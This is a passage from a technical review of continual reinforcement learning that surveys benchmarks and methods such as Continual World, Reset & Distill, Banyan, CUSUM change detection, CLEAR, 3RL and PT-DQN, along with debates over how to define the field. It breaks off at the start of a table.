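Transfer also depends on the order of the sub-tasks. PackNet's average transfer was 0.21 in the standard order but −0.04 over 20 random orders of the ten sub-tasks, and that of elastic weight consolidation fell from 0.05 to −0.31. The ranking of the methods by final success rate did not change, but a transfer score from a single order is a weak basis for comparing methods.

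### Why replay failed here

The racetrack was an easier test of replay, because Bagus and Gepperth never retested the robot on an earlier track. One difficulty in Continual World is the amount of old data. Halfway through the twentieth sub-task, Perfect Memory has stored 19.5 million steps, of which 500,000 are new. A batch of 512 then contains about 13 steps from the current sub-task. A batch of 128, the size the other methods used, would contain about three, and replay with that batch size did no better than fine-tuning. Larger batches raised the success rate, but only to between 0.1 and 0.15.

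Wołczyk and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to the critic. With replay, the critic must keep estimating values for every earlier sub-task while it learns the current one. Performance also collapsed when they used elastic weight consolidation to restrict the critic as well as the actor. The racetrack robot had a single reward formula and a discount factor of 0.75, so an error ten steps ahead kept only 6% of its weight. Continual World has a different reward function for each sub-task and a discount factor of 0.99, so the same error keeps 90% of its weight. Mistakes in the critic could plausibly spread much further there, but no experiment has tested whether this explains the difference.

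Agents trained with A-GEM, which alters updates that conflict with stored examples, forgot nearly as much as agents trained with fine-tuning. Wołczyk and colleagues suspect that gradients in reinforcement learning are too noisy for A-GEM's conflict test to work.

### Which parts of the learner carry transfer

*Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues, 2022) was the next study by some of the same researchers. For all 100 pairs of sub-tasks, the researchers kept some components of the learner from the first sub-task and reset the others before the second. The components were the actor's weights, the critic's weights and the policy that collects the first 10,000 steps of data.

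| Kept from the first sub-task | Average forward transfer |
|---|---|
| Critic | 0.20 |
| Exploration policy | 0.09 |
| Actor | 0.06 |
| All three | 0.35 |
| Critic, with everything but its output head frozen | −1.29 |
| Old steps, mixed into the new replay buffer | −0.82 |
| Stored outputs of the old actor, to imitate | 0.01 |
| Stored outputs of the old actor and critic, to imitate | −0.56 |

The effects of the three components add up. The critic contributes the most, but only as a starting point that training can change. Freezing its first two layers gave a transfer of −0.36, while freezing the last two gave 0.07. One would expect the opposite from image recognition, where networks commonly reuse early layers unchanged. Wołczyk and colleagues suggest that the critic learns more abstract skills and that its early layers must change to apply them to new inputs.

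In the pairs in the bottom half of the table, new steps made up at least half of the buffer by the end, so a shortage of new data cannot fully explain why replay failed. Storing raw steps did a lot of harm, while storing the old actor's outputs did none. The actor's stored outputs are fixed, like labels in supervised learning, but the critic's target for a stored step keeps changing during training.

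The best combination of choices, called ClonEx-SAC, stores 10,000 states with the actor's outputs at the end of each sub-task and trains later versions of the actor to imitate those outputs. It leaves the critic free to change. When a new sub-task starts, it tries out all the old policy heads and uses the one with the highest return to collect the first data.

On CW20, ClonEx-SAC reached a final success rate of 0.87 and a forward transfer of 0.54, compared with 0.80 and 0.18 for PackNet in the same study. ClonEx-SAC's forward transfer nearly matches the reference value, which rises to 0.55 after allowing for better exploration.

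Some of this transfer is closer to finding an old solution than to applying knowledge to something new. The second half of CW20 repeats the sub-tasks from the first half, so the agent already has a head that solves each one. Trying out the old heads raised the transfer of the imitation method from 0.36 to 0.54 on CW20, but only from 0.41 to 0.44 on the ten-sub-task version without repeats. ClonEx-SAC also needs task identities and must keep data from every earlier sub-task.

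### When earlier learning does harm

A different choice of sub-tasks gives a much less encouraging result. *Reset & Distill* (Ahn, Hyeon et al., 2024) trained SAC and PPO agents to sweep an object into a hole, then push a puck around a wall, then close a window, for three million steps each. Both algorithms learn the second and third sub-tasks easily from scratch, but after the sweeping, both failed completely at pushing the puck. This cannot be the usual trade-off between stability and plasticity, because the agents were trained by fine-tuning, which does nothing to preserve old skills.

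Loss of plasticity does not explain it well either. Four remedies for plasticity loss, including the CReLU units that had helped Atari agents, left success on the second sub-task far below that of a new agent. The agent also did much better on the third sub-task than on the second, which would be odd if its network had lost the ability to learn. Ahn and colleagues call the problem negative transfer and argue that it depends on which sub-task came before.

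They then ran 780 experiments with pairs drawn from 24 Meta-World problems. PPO generally suffered more than SAC. With SAC, plate-sliding sub-tasks rarely caused or suffered harm. Pushing did little harm when it came first but suffered when it came second, and sweeping both caused and suffered harm.

The remedy, Reset & Distill, uses two actors. The online actor and its critic learn each sub-task from random weights, with nothing carried over. The offline actor never interacts with the environment. It learns to imitate the online actor on the new sub-task, and it uses a small store of states and action probabilities to keep imitating the earlier online actors on the old sub-tasks. The online networks are then reset.

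Ahn and colleagues measured transfer as an agent's success rate at the end of a sub-task minus the success rate of an agent trained only on that sub-task. The table gives the averages for sequences they built to have either little or severe negative transfer.

| Method | Transfer, easy sequence (SAC) | Transfer, hard sequence (SAC) | Transfer, hard sequence (PPO) | Forgetting, hard sequence (SAC) |
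|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | −0.096 | −0.500 | −0.624 | 0.504 |
| Elastic weight consolidation | −0.071 | −0.457 | −0.676 | 0.512 |
| ClonEx (imitation only, for PPO) | −0.057 | −0.513 | −0.608 | 0.005 |
| Reset & Distill | −0.002 | −0.041 | 0.025 | 0.008 |

ClonEx forgot almost nothing on the hard sequence but lost half of its success rate to negative transfer. Reset & Distill avoided both problems.

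A learner that starts each sub-task from random weights reuses nothing, so its past cannot speed up learning and its transfer is close to 0 by design. Ahn and colleagues selected sub-tasks that an agent can learn almost perfectly from scratch and measured final success. That score can reveal harm from earlier learning, but it has hardly any room to show a benefit and ignores learning speed. Their results therefore do not contradict the 0.54 that ClonEx-SAC achieved on CW20, a different sequence, because that score measures speed.

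Reset & Distill is still a useful baseline, because a method that reuses old knowledge should beat one that ignores it. Ahn and colleagues also tested a variant that resets the learner but feeds it features from the old network, and it also struggled to push the puck. The conference version, *Prevalence of Negative Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Ahn, Hyeon and colleagues, 2025), reports that methods designed to enhance positive transfer did not solve the problem either.

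### Many puzzles in every sub-task

In all these sequences, a sub-task is one problem, such as closing a window, with varying object positions. In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning* (June 2026), Seth, Shah and colleagues asked what happens when each sub-task contains many different problems.

Banyan is a 6 × 6 grid environment with walls and objects. The agent must produce a goal object by following a recipe it cannot see. For example, it might have to merge two objects by placing them side by side, transform the result, and merge that with a third object. The rules for merging and transforming never change. The agent gets a reward of 1 for success, and merging the wrong pair can end the episode with a reward of −1.

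A puzzle has a layout (the walls and the starting positions), a recipe shape (which steps depend on which) and a choice of objects to fill the recipe. When the objects change but the recipe shape doesn't, the order of steps stays the same, but a new shape requires a new order. Recipes have one to six levels, and the easier ones serve as practice for the harder ones.

A sub-task here is a pool of puzzles, from which the environment draws a new one for every episode. An environment shift replaces the pool with another. Seth and colleagues varied the number of puzzles in the pool and kept the training time at 100 million steps per sub-task. They measured backward transfer as the change in success on an old sub-task since its training ended. They also measured a transfer gap at each boundary:

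Transfer gap = success at the start of a sub-task − success at the end of the previous one

Unlike Continual World's forward transfer, the transfer gap does not involve an agent trained from scratch. A gap of 0 means the agent's performance did not drop at the boundary. The gap does not measure how good the agent was or how fast it learns afterwards.

With a single shift, more variety in the first pool helped. Seth and colleagues increased the number of layouts or object choices in that pool from 1 to 10,000, or the number of recipe shapes from 1 to 256, and tested the agent on a second pool of new examples of the same kind. In each case the gap shrank towards 0. This held for PPO and for a Q-learning method without a replay buffer. The Q-learner's predictions were also more accurate on the first data from the new pool.

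Only a greater variety of recipe shapes also improved backward transfer. The same order of steps works for every layout and choice of objects, but each recipe shape needs a different order, so an agent trained on many shapes can learn more that is useful in other sub-tasks.

The long sequence had ten pools and nine shifts, with three runs per setting. Each pool had n layouts and n recipe shapes, so n = 256 gave 65,536 combinations at the deepest level. At high n, the agent started each new pool performing about as well as it had by the end of the previous one, but it soon stopped improving.

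| Puzzles per pool | End of pool 1 | End of pool 10 | Pool 1, retested after pool 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 16 | 0.69 | 0.94 | not stated |
| n = 256 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Success at n = 256 rose only from 0.79 to 0.81 between the third and tenth pools. The final score fell steadily as n increased from 16 to 256, passing through 0.89, 0.87 and 0.83.

The last column shows the strangest result. After 900 million steps without practice on the first pool, the agent solved 93% of its puzzles, more than when it was training on that pool and more than the 81% it solved in the pool it had just trained on. Seth and colleagues conclude that the updates keep refining what all the pools share at the expense of what is specific to the new one. They suggest that the features a network learns first may bias everything it learns later, an effect known as primacy bias, but they did not test this. Primacy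 bias would fit the gap between 93% and 81%, since a purely general skill should work about equally well on both pools.

"Inhibits" could mislead, though. An agent trained from random weights on one pool at n = 256 reached 0.77, and the experienced agent reached 0.81 on its tenth pool. If the pools are equally hard, earlier experience still helped by 0.04, compared with 0.25 at n = 16, and did not make the agent worse than a beginner, unlike in Ahn and colleagues' failures. Part of the difference between the two gains may come from practice time. If 100 million steps are spread evenly over the deepest combinations, each gets about 390,000 steps at n = 16 but only about 1,500 at n = 256, which is fewer than six full-length episodes.

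Seth and colleagues tried several ways to remove the plateau:

- Continual backpropagation, which keeps replacing little-used units to preserve plasticity, did not restore improvement.
- Replay did not either, although the agent went back to earlier pools and collected fresh experience there, at a cost of 20% more steps.
- With a separate output head for each pool, success dropped to about 0.1 at every boundary before recovering, and the gain on old pools disappeared.
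- Larger networks and a Transformer instead of a recurrent network gave the same pattern.

The pattern also appeared in Kinetix, a simulation in which the agent controls motors and thrusters to bring two shapes together. Success rates were lower, but agents again improved steadily with a moderate number of puzzles. With a very large number, they plateaued and performed better on old pools.

Seth and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They changed one component at a time, so a combination of remedies might work. Their worlds are far simpler than real ones, much larger networks might behave differently, and most of the long experiments had only three runs per setting. Poor tuning for varied pools probably doesn't explain their results, though, because they chose the main settings on sequences with 128 of the hardest puzzles per pool.

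### What has changed since 2021

In the 2021 results, methods that knew the task identity forgot very little, and plain fine-tuning was hard to beat on transfer. But fine-tuning does not always produce the positive transfer seen in those results. *Principled Fast and Meta Knowledge Learners for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports forward transfer of −0.294 for fine-tuning, −0.111 for PackNet and −0.063 for progressive networks on a Meta-World sequence, although PackNet and progressive networks still forgot nothing.

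Researchers cannot compare such results directly with those from 2021, even when the sequences have the same name. *Continual Knowledge Adaptation for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the twenty sub-tasks of CW20 but builds them from a newer version of Meta-World, in which the agent observes 39 numbers instead of 12.

In the Banyan results, an agent could cross all nine boundaries with almost no loss and still make little progress, so a good score at the boundary is no longer evidence that an agent will keep learning. Wołczyk and colleagues' measure is less affected by this problem because it compares whole learning curves with those of a new agent.

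Continual World also showed almost no backward transfer, with averages between 0.00 and 0.04, whereas varied pools in Banyan raised success on an old sub-task by 0.16. Continual World's separate heads may be one reason, since separate heads removed this gain in Banyan. But sharing a head would not necessarily restore it. When Wołczyk and colleagues replaced the separate heads with a single one and added the task identity as an input, the forward transfer of elastic weight consolidation on ten sub-tasks fell from 0.02 to −0.25. Banyan's observations include the goal object, which identifies the task for a single head, while Continual World's 12-number observations do not show whether the arm should push a puck or close a window.

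## Recognising a shift that is not announced

Continual World and COOM give the agent a task identity, and Coursey and colleagues told their robots when a leg was missing. Outside a simulator, an agent might not be told that a carpet has changed or a motor has worn out. It has to detect the shift itself, or learn in a way that does not depend on detecting it.

### What an agent may be told

A researcher can tell the agent when the sub-task changes (the boundaries), which sub-task it is in (the identity), both or neither, and can choose differently for training and testing. Giving the agent the identity at every step also reveals the boundaries, because the identity changes when the sub-task does.

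*Task-Agnostic Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Caccia, Mueller and colleagues, 2022) calls a method task-aware if it observes the sub-task's identity and task-agnostic if it does not. A task-agnostic agent may also have to work out when the sub-task changed.

| Method | Signals in training | Signals in testing | What goes wrong without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic weight consolidation, one head | Boundary | None | No cue for saving the weights and their importance |
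| A-GEM, one head | Boundary | None | No cue for adding examples to the memory |
| PackNet | Boundary and identity | Identity | No way to choose which weights to freeze or use |
| Separate output heads | Identity | Identity | No way to choose a head |
| OWL | Boundary and the next identity | None; a bandit picks the head | No cue for adding a head and emptying the buffer |

Another signal can sometimes replace an announced task boundary. Memory Aware Synapses, a relative of elastic weight consolidation, measures each weight's importance by how sensitive the network's outputs are to it. Meinert and colleagues describe a version by Aljundi and others that updates these importance values whenever the training loss levels off, using a small buffer of difficult examples. All its tests used supervised learning, including one in which a robot imitated an expert. The loss is a less reliable cue in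 reinforcement learning because the training targets change as the agent learns.

### Detecting a change by adding up errors

An agent can look for a shift by predicting what will happen next and checking whether its predictions get worse. A single bad prediction proves little, so a cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence over time. Let x_t be the prediction error at step t minus its usual average, so that x_t averages 0 while the rules stay fixed. The detector keeps a running sum S:

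S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − k)

The detector raises an alarm when S reaches a threshold h. The drift allowance k is the extra error it tolerates at each step.

With k = 0.5 and h = 5, the sum loses 0.5 per step on average before a shift, and the maximum with 0 stops it from going negative. If the average error then rises to 1, the sum gains 0.5 per step and reaches 5 after about ten steps. A one-off error of 3 would raise the sum only to 2.5, and five ordinary steps would bring it back to 0.

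If the new average is μ, the delay is roughly

h / (μ − k)

An average of 0.6 would take about 50 steps to trigger the alarm. An average below 0.5 would trigger it only by chance. Raising the threshold to 10 would prevent some false alarms but double the delay.

Until it detects a shift, the agent acts on outdated rules. *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019) discusses earlier work on agents that follow the best policy for the rules they assume while running a change detector. Such agents lose reward when detection is late. An alternative method uses two thresholds to switch between policies, giving up a little reward to detect changes sooner, presumably because the most rewarding action is not always the most informative one. But it requires complete knowledge of the rules in every context, and it includes no method for choosing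 the thresholds.

Cossu and colleagues write that detectors based on errors suit real drift, in which old answers become wrong, while detectors that compare input distributions suit virtual drift. For example, a test on the starting images would miss the mirrored camera, but errors in a model of the robot's movements would reveal it.

### False alarms and missed changes

Prediction errors can rise because the agent has improved. Suppose a robot vacuum learns to cross a high doorstep and enters a room for the first time. Its model predicts badly there, and if the error averages 1, the alarm goes off at about the tenth step. Under Wibowo and colleagues' definition, this is not a shift, because the room was always there and only the policy has changed. An agent that treated the alarm as a task boundary might freeze weights or add an output head in the middle of a sub-task.

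Errors in Q-values are an even worse signal of a shift. In the two-step corridor described earlier, the target for the step from A rose from 0 on the first walk to 0.9 on the second. A detector that monitored Q-values would record an error of 0.9 even though the environment never changed. A model that predicts only the next observation and reward avoids this problem because its targets do not contain the agent's own estimates.

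Learning can also hide a real shift. Suppose the detector's "usual average" dates from early training, when the error was 2, and training has since reduced the error to 0.5. A shift that triples the error to 1.5 still leaves it below the old average, so the sum stays at 0. Continually updating the average would fix this, but an average that follows the errors too quickly would rise with them after a shift and hide it again.

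A change in a place the agent never visits produces no errors. This can be harmless, but if someone removes a barrier from a short route to the charger, a robot that has learned the long way round may never find out. The risk grows as the robot improves, since it takes fewer random detours.

Rare visits cause a similar problem. If the robot spends one step in 50 in a changed room and its error there is 1, each visit adds 0.5 to the sum and the next step removes it. A separate sum for each room would reach 5 after ten visits, but ten visits take 500 steps.

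### Keeping a model for each context

After an alarm, the agent has to decide what to do with its existing knowledge. Some algorithms discard it and start again. Padakandla and colleagues point out that if an environment alternates between two settings, A and B, such algorithms relearn each one every time it returns.

da Silva, Basso and colleagues (2006), in *Dealing with Non-Stationary Environments Using Context Detection*, proposed a method, RL-CD, that keeps what it learned. Here a context is a set of rules that may return. RL-CD works as follows:

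1. For every known context, it stores an estimate of the transitions and rewards.
2. As new experience arrives, it scores each context by how badly its estimates fit.
3. It treats the context with the lowest error score as the active one.
4. If all the scores are high, it creates a new context.

Suppose a traffic-light controller has one model for the morning and one for the evening. If the morning model has an error score of 0.2 and the evening model 0.9, the controller uses the morning model. If the scores later become 0.8 and 0.7 and the limit is 0.5, neither model fits, and the controller starts a third one, perhaps for the traffic after a football match. The method detects when the context changes and identifies which context applies, without needing the number of contexts in advance.

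Padakandla and colleagues object that RL-CD needs a lot of memory and detects new contexts with a heuristic that is hard to interpret. With 100 states and 4 actions, each context needs 40,000 transition probabilities (100 × 100 × 4) and 400 rewards, while a Q-table has 400 entries.

Context Q-learning stores one set of Q-values per context and no model. It applies a change-detection algorithm to the observed states and rewards. When the algorithm finds a change, the agent switches to the Q-values of the next context and continues to improve them. The method was tested on randomly generated decision processes, the energy management of a sensor, and traffic signals.

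Context Q-learning assumes that the order of the environments is known, for example A, B, A, B. The agent therefore only has to detect when a change happens, and it can tell from the order which environment comes next. If the agent missed the first switch from A to B, it would train A's Q-values on data from B, and the next detected change would move it to B's Q-values just as A returned.

Much of the research on inferring contexts avoids the detection problem. Khetarpal and colleagues note that it often assumes an oracle that signals the change points, which limits how much history the agent must examine. They also criticise change-point methods for reacting to changes without anticipating them, and for making little use of what sub-tasks have in common.

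### Inferring a variable that drifts

A slow drift has no boundary to find. If the average error grows by 0.01 per step, the detector above does nothing for the first 50 steps and raises its alarm at about step 82, which marks no particular change in the environment. An agent that kept updating its model might hold the error below 0.5 and never trigger the alarm.

Xie and colleagues instead infer the hidden variable that causes the shift. In their setting, this variable changes between episodes but not within them. Their algorithm, Lifelong Latent Actor-Critic (LILAC), adds three components to an actor-critic. The first estimates the hidden variable from an episode's experience. The second uses this estimate to predict states and rewards, which keeps the estimate tied to the environment. The third predicts the variable's next value from earlier ones. The actor and critic receive the estimate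 as an additional input.

Suppose a drone meets a headwind of 1 metre per second in one episode, then 2, then 3. A policy that merely keeps adapting would start the fourth episode tuned to a wind of 3 at best. LILAC's policy could start with a prediction of 4. Xie and colleagues argue that this should make their method less sensitive to how fast the environment changes, because one policy covers all the values and only its input has to change.

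The method still depends on a kind of boundary, since the agent knows when each episode ends, which is when the variable may change. It also needs the changes to follow a pattern. If the wind jumped at random, its past values would not help predict the next one.

### CLEAR: replay that ignores boundaries

An agent can also learn without estimating when or how its environment changes. *Experience Replay for Continual Learning* (Rolnick, Ahuja et al., 2018) introduced CLEAR, an actor-critic method that stores all its experience in one buffer. Each training batch is half new experience, for plasticity, and half replayed experience, for stability. This mix stays the same whether or not the environment changes.

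Replayed steps come from older policies, so CLEAR weights each step by the current policy's probability of taking the same action, divided by the old policy's probability. If the old policy chose an action with probability 0.5 and the current one would choose it with probability 0.1, the weight is 0.2. An upper limit on the weights prevents a few steps from dominating.

CLEAR also trains the network to imitate its past self on the replayed steps. If μ(a) is the old probability of action a and π(a) the current one, the penalties are

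L_policy = Σ μ(a) · log[μ(a) / π(a)]

L_value = (current value estimate − stored value estimate)²

Suppose the old policy chose between two actions with equal probability. If the current policy chooses them with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, the first penalty is about 0.51. At 0.99 and 0.01, it is about 1.61. The penalty grows without limit as the probability of either action approaches zero, which discourages the policy from dropping actions it used to take.

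Rolnick and colleagues tested CLEAR on three sub-tasks in DMLab, a set of first-person 3D environments, and cycled through them repeatedly. The scores are average rewards over all of training.

| Training | Explore | Collect objects | Keys and doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate network for each sub-task | 29.24 | 8.79 | 19.91 |
| One network, all sub-tasks at once | 32.35 | 8.81 | 20.56 |
| One network, in sequence | 17.99 | 5.01 | 10.87 |
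| CLEAR, in sequence | 31.40 | 8.00 | 18.13 |
| CLEAR without imitation | 28.66 | 7.79 | 16.63 |
| CLEAR with replay only | 31.09 | 7.48 | 13.39 |

CLEAR recovered most of the performance lost in sequential training, and replay alone accounted for most of that gain. The version without imitation dropped both imitation penalties at once, so it does not show whether imitating old value estimates is useful. In Continual World, Wołczyk and colleagues found that doing so harmed transfer.

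To test plasticity, Rolnick and colleagues inserted a fourth sub-task at different points in the cycle. CLEAR learned it equally well whether it appeared early or late. With replay only, performance on it was worse the later it appeared, because it made up a smaller share of the buffer. Scores were nearly the same with a buffer capacity of 5 million as with 50 million.

The three sub-tasks do not contradict one another, since one network that learned them all at once did at least as well as three separate ones. Rolnick and colleagues mention driving on the left and on the right as an example of sub-tasks that could interfere. Kessler and colleagues argue that replay methods such as CLEAR fail in that case, because the buffer would mix contradictory rewards. The imitation penalties could make matters worse by discouraging the network from departing from behaviour that is now wrong, but Rolnick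 and colleagues did not test this.

### 3RL: a memory of the last few steps

An agent needs more than its current observation to separate contradictory sub-tasks. Caccia and colleagues combine SAC and replay with a recurrent network, which summarises a sequence as it reads it, and call the method replay-based recurrent reinforcement learning (3RL). On the robot tasks, the recurrent network reads the state, action and reward from each of the latest 15 steps and condenses them into 30 numbers, z. The actor and critic receive z along with the current state.

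One of their test problems shows why this can work. The agent moves along a line (or through a space of up to 32 dimensions), and its reward is a quadratic function of its position that differs between sub-tasks. Take two rewards of this kind:

r = −(s − 3)² and r = −(s + 3)²

At position 0, both sub-tasks give a reward of −9, so the agent cannot tell which one it is in. If it moves to 1, it gets −4 in one and −16 in the other, and it can identify the sub-task by remembering that reward. An agent without memory would do best on average by staying at 0, like the replay agent that held its pendulum halfway between two goals.

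In over 80,000 runs on such problems with randomly chosen settings, 3RL's advantage was clearest with many dimensions and few training steps. Among the best 10% of runs, no method stood out. The memory seems to have made good results easier to obtain without raising the best achievable score.

### What 3RL did on Meta-World

For a harder test, Caccia and colleagues used two sequences of robot-arm sub-tasks. CW10 has the ten sub-tasks from Continual World, with a million steps each, and MW20 has the first 20 from Meta-World in alphabetical order, with 500,000 steps each. They ran every method eight times, comparing 3RL with plain replay, replay that received the sub-task's identity as an input, and replay with a separate head for each sub-task. In some runs, they limited data from earlier sub-tasks to 80% of training. Without the limit, when an agent was on its tenth sub-task, 90% of its training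 would use data from the other nine.

3RL beat all of these methods, including those given the sub-task identity, on both sequences. On MW20 it was also the only method to match its own multi-task version, which trained on all 20 sub-tasks at once and so did not face forgetting.

An agent that has to guess its sub-task should not beat one that knows it, so Caccia and colleagues tested several explanations:

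- **The recurrent network might simply be a better learner.** On single sub-tasks it lowered performance by 8.2% on average. This depended on the training settings, however. In an earlier version of the paper, Caccia and colleagues report that it did far better on single sub-tasks without a limit on the size of the gradients, a limit that their sequential agents needed.
- **It might keep the weights more stable.** It did not. The weights of all the methods moved more as training went on, with a spike at every new sub-task.
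- **Separate heads might need more data than the agent had.** Doubling the steps on MW20 did narrow the gap between 3RL and the multi-head agent. It did not help the agent that received the identity as an input, and that agent has fewer extra weights to train.
- **Memory might reduce conflict between sub-tasks.** The evidence favours this explanation. Across methods and runs, the success rate had a correlation of −0.75 with the variance of the gradients, which served as the measure of conflict, and of −0.81 with the instability of the Q-values.

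Caccia and colleagues suggest that the memory relates a new sub-task to familiar ones. Opening and closing a door both start with grasping the handle, and the memory could then signal whether to pull or push. Giving the agent each sub-task's identity would distinguish the two equally well, but would not indicate that they start the same way. The correlation between calmer gradients and better learning does not prove this explanation, since agents that learn well may have calmer gradients for other reasons. But on the sub-tasks that the sequential agents managed to learn, except the first, where there was nothing to transfer, 3RL learned faster than an agent trained on that sub-task alone.

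The sequential agents learned only four of the ten sub-tasks in CW10: hammering, closing a tap, pressing a handle and closing a window. The multi-task standard is not very high either. On another set of ten sub-tasks, a multi-task agent with separate heads reached a success rate of 58% after 20 million steps. 3RL could therefore match joint training without solving the sequence. Caccia and colleagues also concede that the sub-tasks are fairly easy to tell apart and that they tested only one robot benchmark.

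3RL also depends on signals. At test time it needs the rewards, which are part of its memory, but not the sub-task's identity. In training, it keeps one buffer for the current sub-task and another for old ones, so it needs a signal when the sub-task changes. Caccia and colleagues suggest sampling recent experience more often instead.

### Results in 2026

In their October 2026 review, Meinert and colleagues call for an agent that keeps learning without being given task boundaries, task identities or resets. They list this as one of ten desirable properties and know of no published agent that has all ten. Recent methods and benchmarks, such as AMSC and the transformed CartPole, often still rely on these signals.

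The clearest example of learning without any signals in the review is PT-DQN, a deep Q-network by Anand and Precup that splits each Q-value into two parts:

Q = permanent part + transient part

The permanent part changes slowly and captures what stays true across conditions, while the transient part quickly learns a correction for the present. If an action is worth 6 on average and 8 at the moment, the permanent part is 6 and the transient part is 2. If a shift then lowers the value to 4, only the transient part has to change, from 2 to −2. The boundary-free version updates the permanent part at fixed intervals and lets the transient part fade gradually, so it doesn't need to detect shifts. It learned in one uninterrupted run in a grid world, Jelly Bean World, while the rewards changed on a schedule hidden from the agent.

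PT-DQN adapts to a change without identifying it. For the object worth +10 and then −10, the permanent part would settle near 0 if both rules applied equally often, and the agent would have to relearn the correction each time a rule returned. RL-CD could instead retrieve the old context, if it identified that context correctly from its error scores.

LiSP, another method in the review, uses a learned model to plan with reusable skills and to avoid situations from which it could not recover. Simulated hopper and four-legged robots controlled by LiSP kept running as their target speed changed, without resets or a separate signal that a new sub-task had begun. But LiSP started from an existing dataset and was given the reward function, so it did not have to learn the new target from experience.

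## Whether continual learning needs sub-tasks at all

PT-DQN's run in Jelly Bean World still had sub-tasks, because the rewards changed on a schedule, though only the researchers knew it. Several recent papers examine whether continual learning should include even this much structure.

### What staged sub-tasks make possible

A staged sequence gives every method the same sub-tasks, in the same order, for the same number of steps, so one agent can't do better than another just by wandering into an easier part of the world.

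Staging also makes forgetting measurable. Continual World's forgetting score needs the success rate at the end of each sub-task, and its forward-transfer score needs a new agent trained on each sub-task alone. Neither score can be computed if the stream has no boundaries. Meinert and colleagues want the field to go beyond staged sequences, but they agree that these sequences allow controlled and reproducible measurements of forgetting and transfer.

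Removing sub-task boundaries also rules out some continual learning methods. When Mohamed, Nekhomiazh and colleagues (2025), in *The Cell Must Go On*, built a game without sub-tasks, they could not use elastic weight consolidation or two other well-known methods that rely on boundaries.

### Change that does not come in stages

The objection is that staged sequences mostly model abrupt changes unrelated to the agent's behaviour. Real change may be gradual, and the agent may cause it. When the ride-hailing company Lyft assigns a driver to a rider, the driver ends up somewhere else, which changes the options for the next rider. Demand also varies with the hour, the season and events such as concerts. It is hard to say where one sub-task would end and the next begin.

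Lyft is a case study in Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), *Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual*, a position paper from June 2026. It lists four sources of change that an agent meets after its release:

- the agent's own actions
- outside changes in the dynamics, such as wear or new regulations
- goals that people revise
- novelty, meaning situations that never came up in training

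Researchers can use sub-tasks to imitate environment shifts such as changes in dynamics or goals. But an agent can also face new situations while every rule stays the same, and a list of rule changes would not include these.

### A definition without sub-tasks

*A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel et al., 2023) defines the field without mentioning sub-tasks. Informally, a problem belongs to continual reinforcement learning if the best agents never stop learning.

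To make this precise, they treat an agent as any function that turns the history of past actions and observations into probabilities for the next action. The researcher picks a set of such functions, called the basis, and learning means switching among its members. For a neural network, the basis could be all possible settings of the weights, and gradient descent would be the rule that picks a new setting after each experience. An agent reaches the basis if there is some possible history after which it behaves like one fixed member forever. The condition for a continual problem is then

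every λ* in Λ* never reaches Λ_B

where Λ_B is the basis and Λ* is the set of best agents, judged for example by average reward.

The first example from Abel and colleagues is a sequence of sub-tasks. An agent moves through ten grid worlds that share their positions and actions but differ in their walls and rewards. At every step there is a 0.1% chance of a switch, so a world lasts 1,000 steps on average. Each world has a different best policy, and the agent sees its position but not which world it is in, so no fixed policy can be best overall. Over 250 runs, a Q-learning agent with a constant learning rate of 0.1 earned more than one whose learning rate shrank to zero, which they call unsurprising.

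Continual problems thus include some sequences of sub-tasks, but not all. Abel and colleagues note that a stream of labelled data is not a continual problem if one fixed classifier is optimal throughout. Split MNIST would therefore not be one, assuming the basis includes a classifier that names all ten digits. A cycle of Atari games would not be one either if a single network could play them all, since the screen shows which game is on. The clearest continual problems have contradictory sub-tasks that keep returning with no signal of which one is active.

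Much of the research on forgetting would then concern problems that are not continual in this sense, as Behdin and colleagues accept. They regard forgetting and loss of plasticity as difficulties that neural networks have in solving continual problems, but which do not make a problem continual.

A weakness of the definition is that whether a problem counts as continual depends on the basis. If the basis for the ten grid worlds included policies with a long memory, one of them might work out the current world from recent rewards and play well in all ten without ever changing, as 3RL's recurrent network tries to do. Abel and colleagues prove that a change of basis can turn a continual problem into an ordinary one. They reply that any definition involving "learning" and "convergence" probably needs an arbitrary reference point, and that in practice memory and computing power limit the choice.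 They also prove that no general procedure can decide whether a given agent will ever settle.

### A fixed world that is too big to learn

An agent may need to keep learning even in a world whose rules never change. Suppose a robot vacuum works in a house with sloping floors. Each step takes it 1 cm too far right in the east wing and 1 cm too far left in the west wing. It alternates between the wings every 1,000 steps. It can store only one steering correction and can't tell which wing it is in.

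The best fixed correction is 0, which leaves an average squared error of 1. If the robot instead moves its correction a tenth of the way towards the latest measurement at every step, it enters each wing with an error of 2 cm, which then shrinks by 10% per step. Its squared errors add up to about 4 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 21 over the 1,000 steps, an average of 0.02. Continual learning therefore does far better than any fixed correction, even though the house never changes.

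Whether a world is "big" depends on the agent. A robot with two corrections and a map, for example, could stop learning. Javed and Sutton's big world hypothesis (2024) holds that the real world is always too big, meaning that an agent lacks the capacity for the best fixed solution and should keep adjusting an approximate one.

Experiments usually create this situation by limiting the agent's memory or network size. Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis*, object that such limits are ad hoc and rule out the benefits of larger networks. They place the agent inside the environment instead. Their example environment is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can carry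 out any computation, so a finite patch of it could be a learning agent, and the rest of the grid would always be larger than that patch.

They show that any agent that stops learning falls short under their own objective, interactivity. In practice, they measure it as how much continuing to learn reduces prediction error, compared with stopping. An agent that stops learning scores zero almost by definition, so the result does not carry over to ordinary rewards. For example, a robot vacuum that only has to keep its battery charged might do perfectly well with a fixed policy, even in an infinite world. Behdin and colleagues similarly concede that a checkers program that has provably solved the game gains nothing from more learning.

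### Replacing the usual assumptions

Bowling and Elelimy argue in *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that standard reinforcement learning rests on four habits that work against continual learning, and that each habit makes the others seem natural.

| Usual foundation | Their objection | Their replacement |
|---|---|---|
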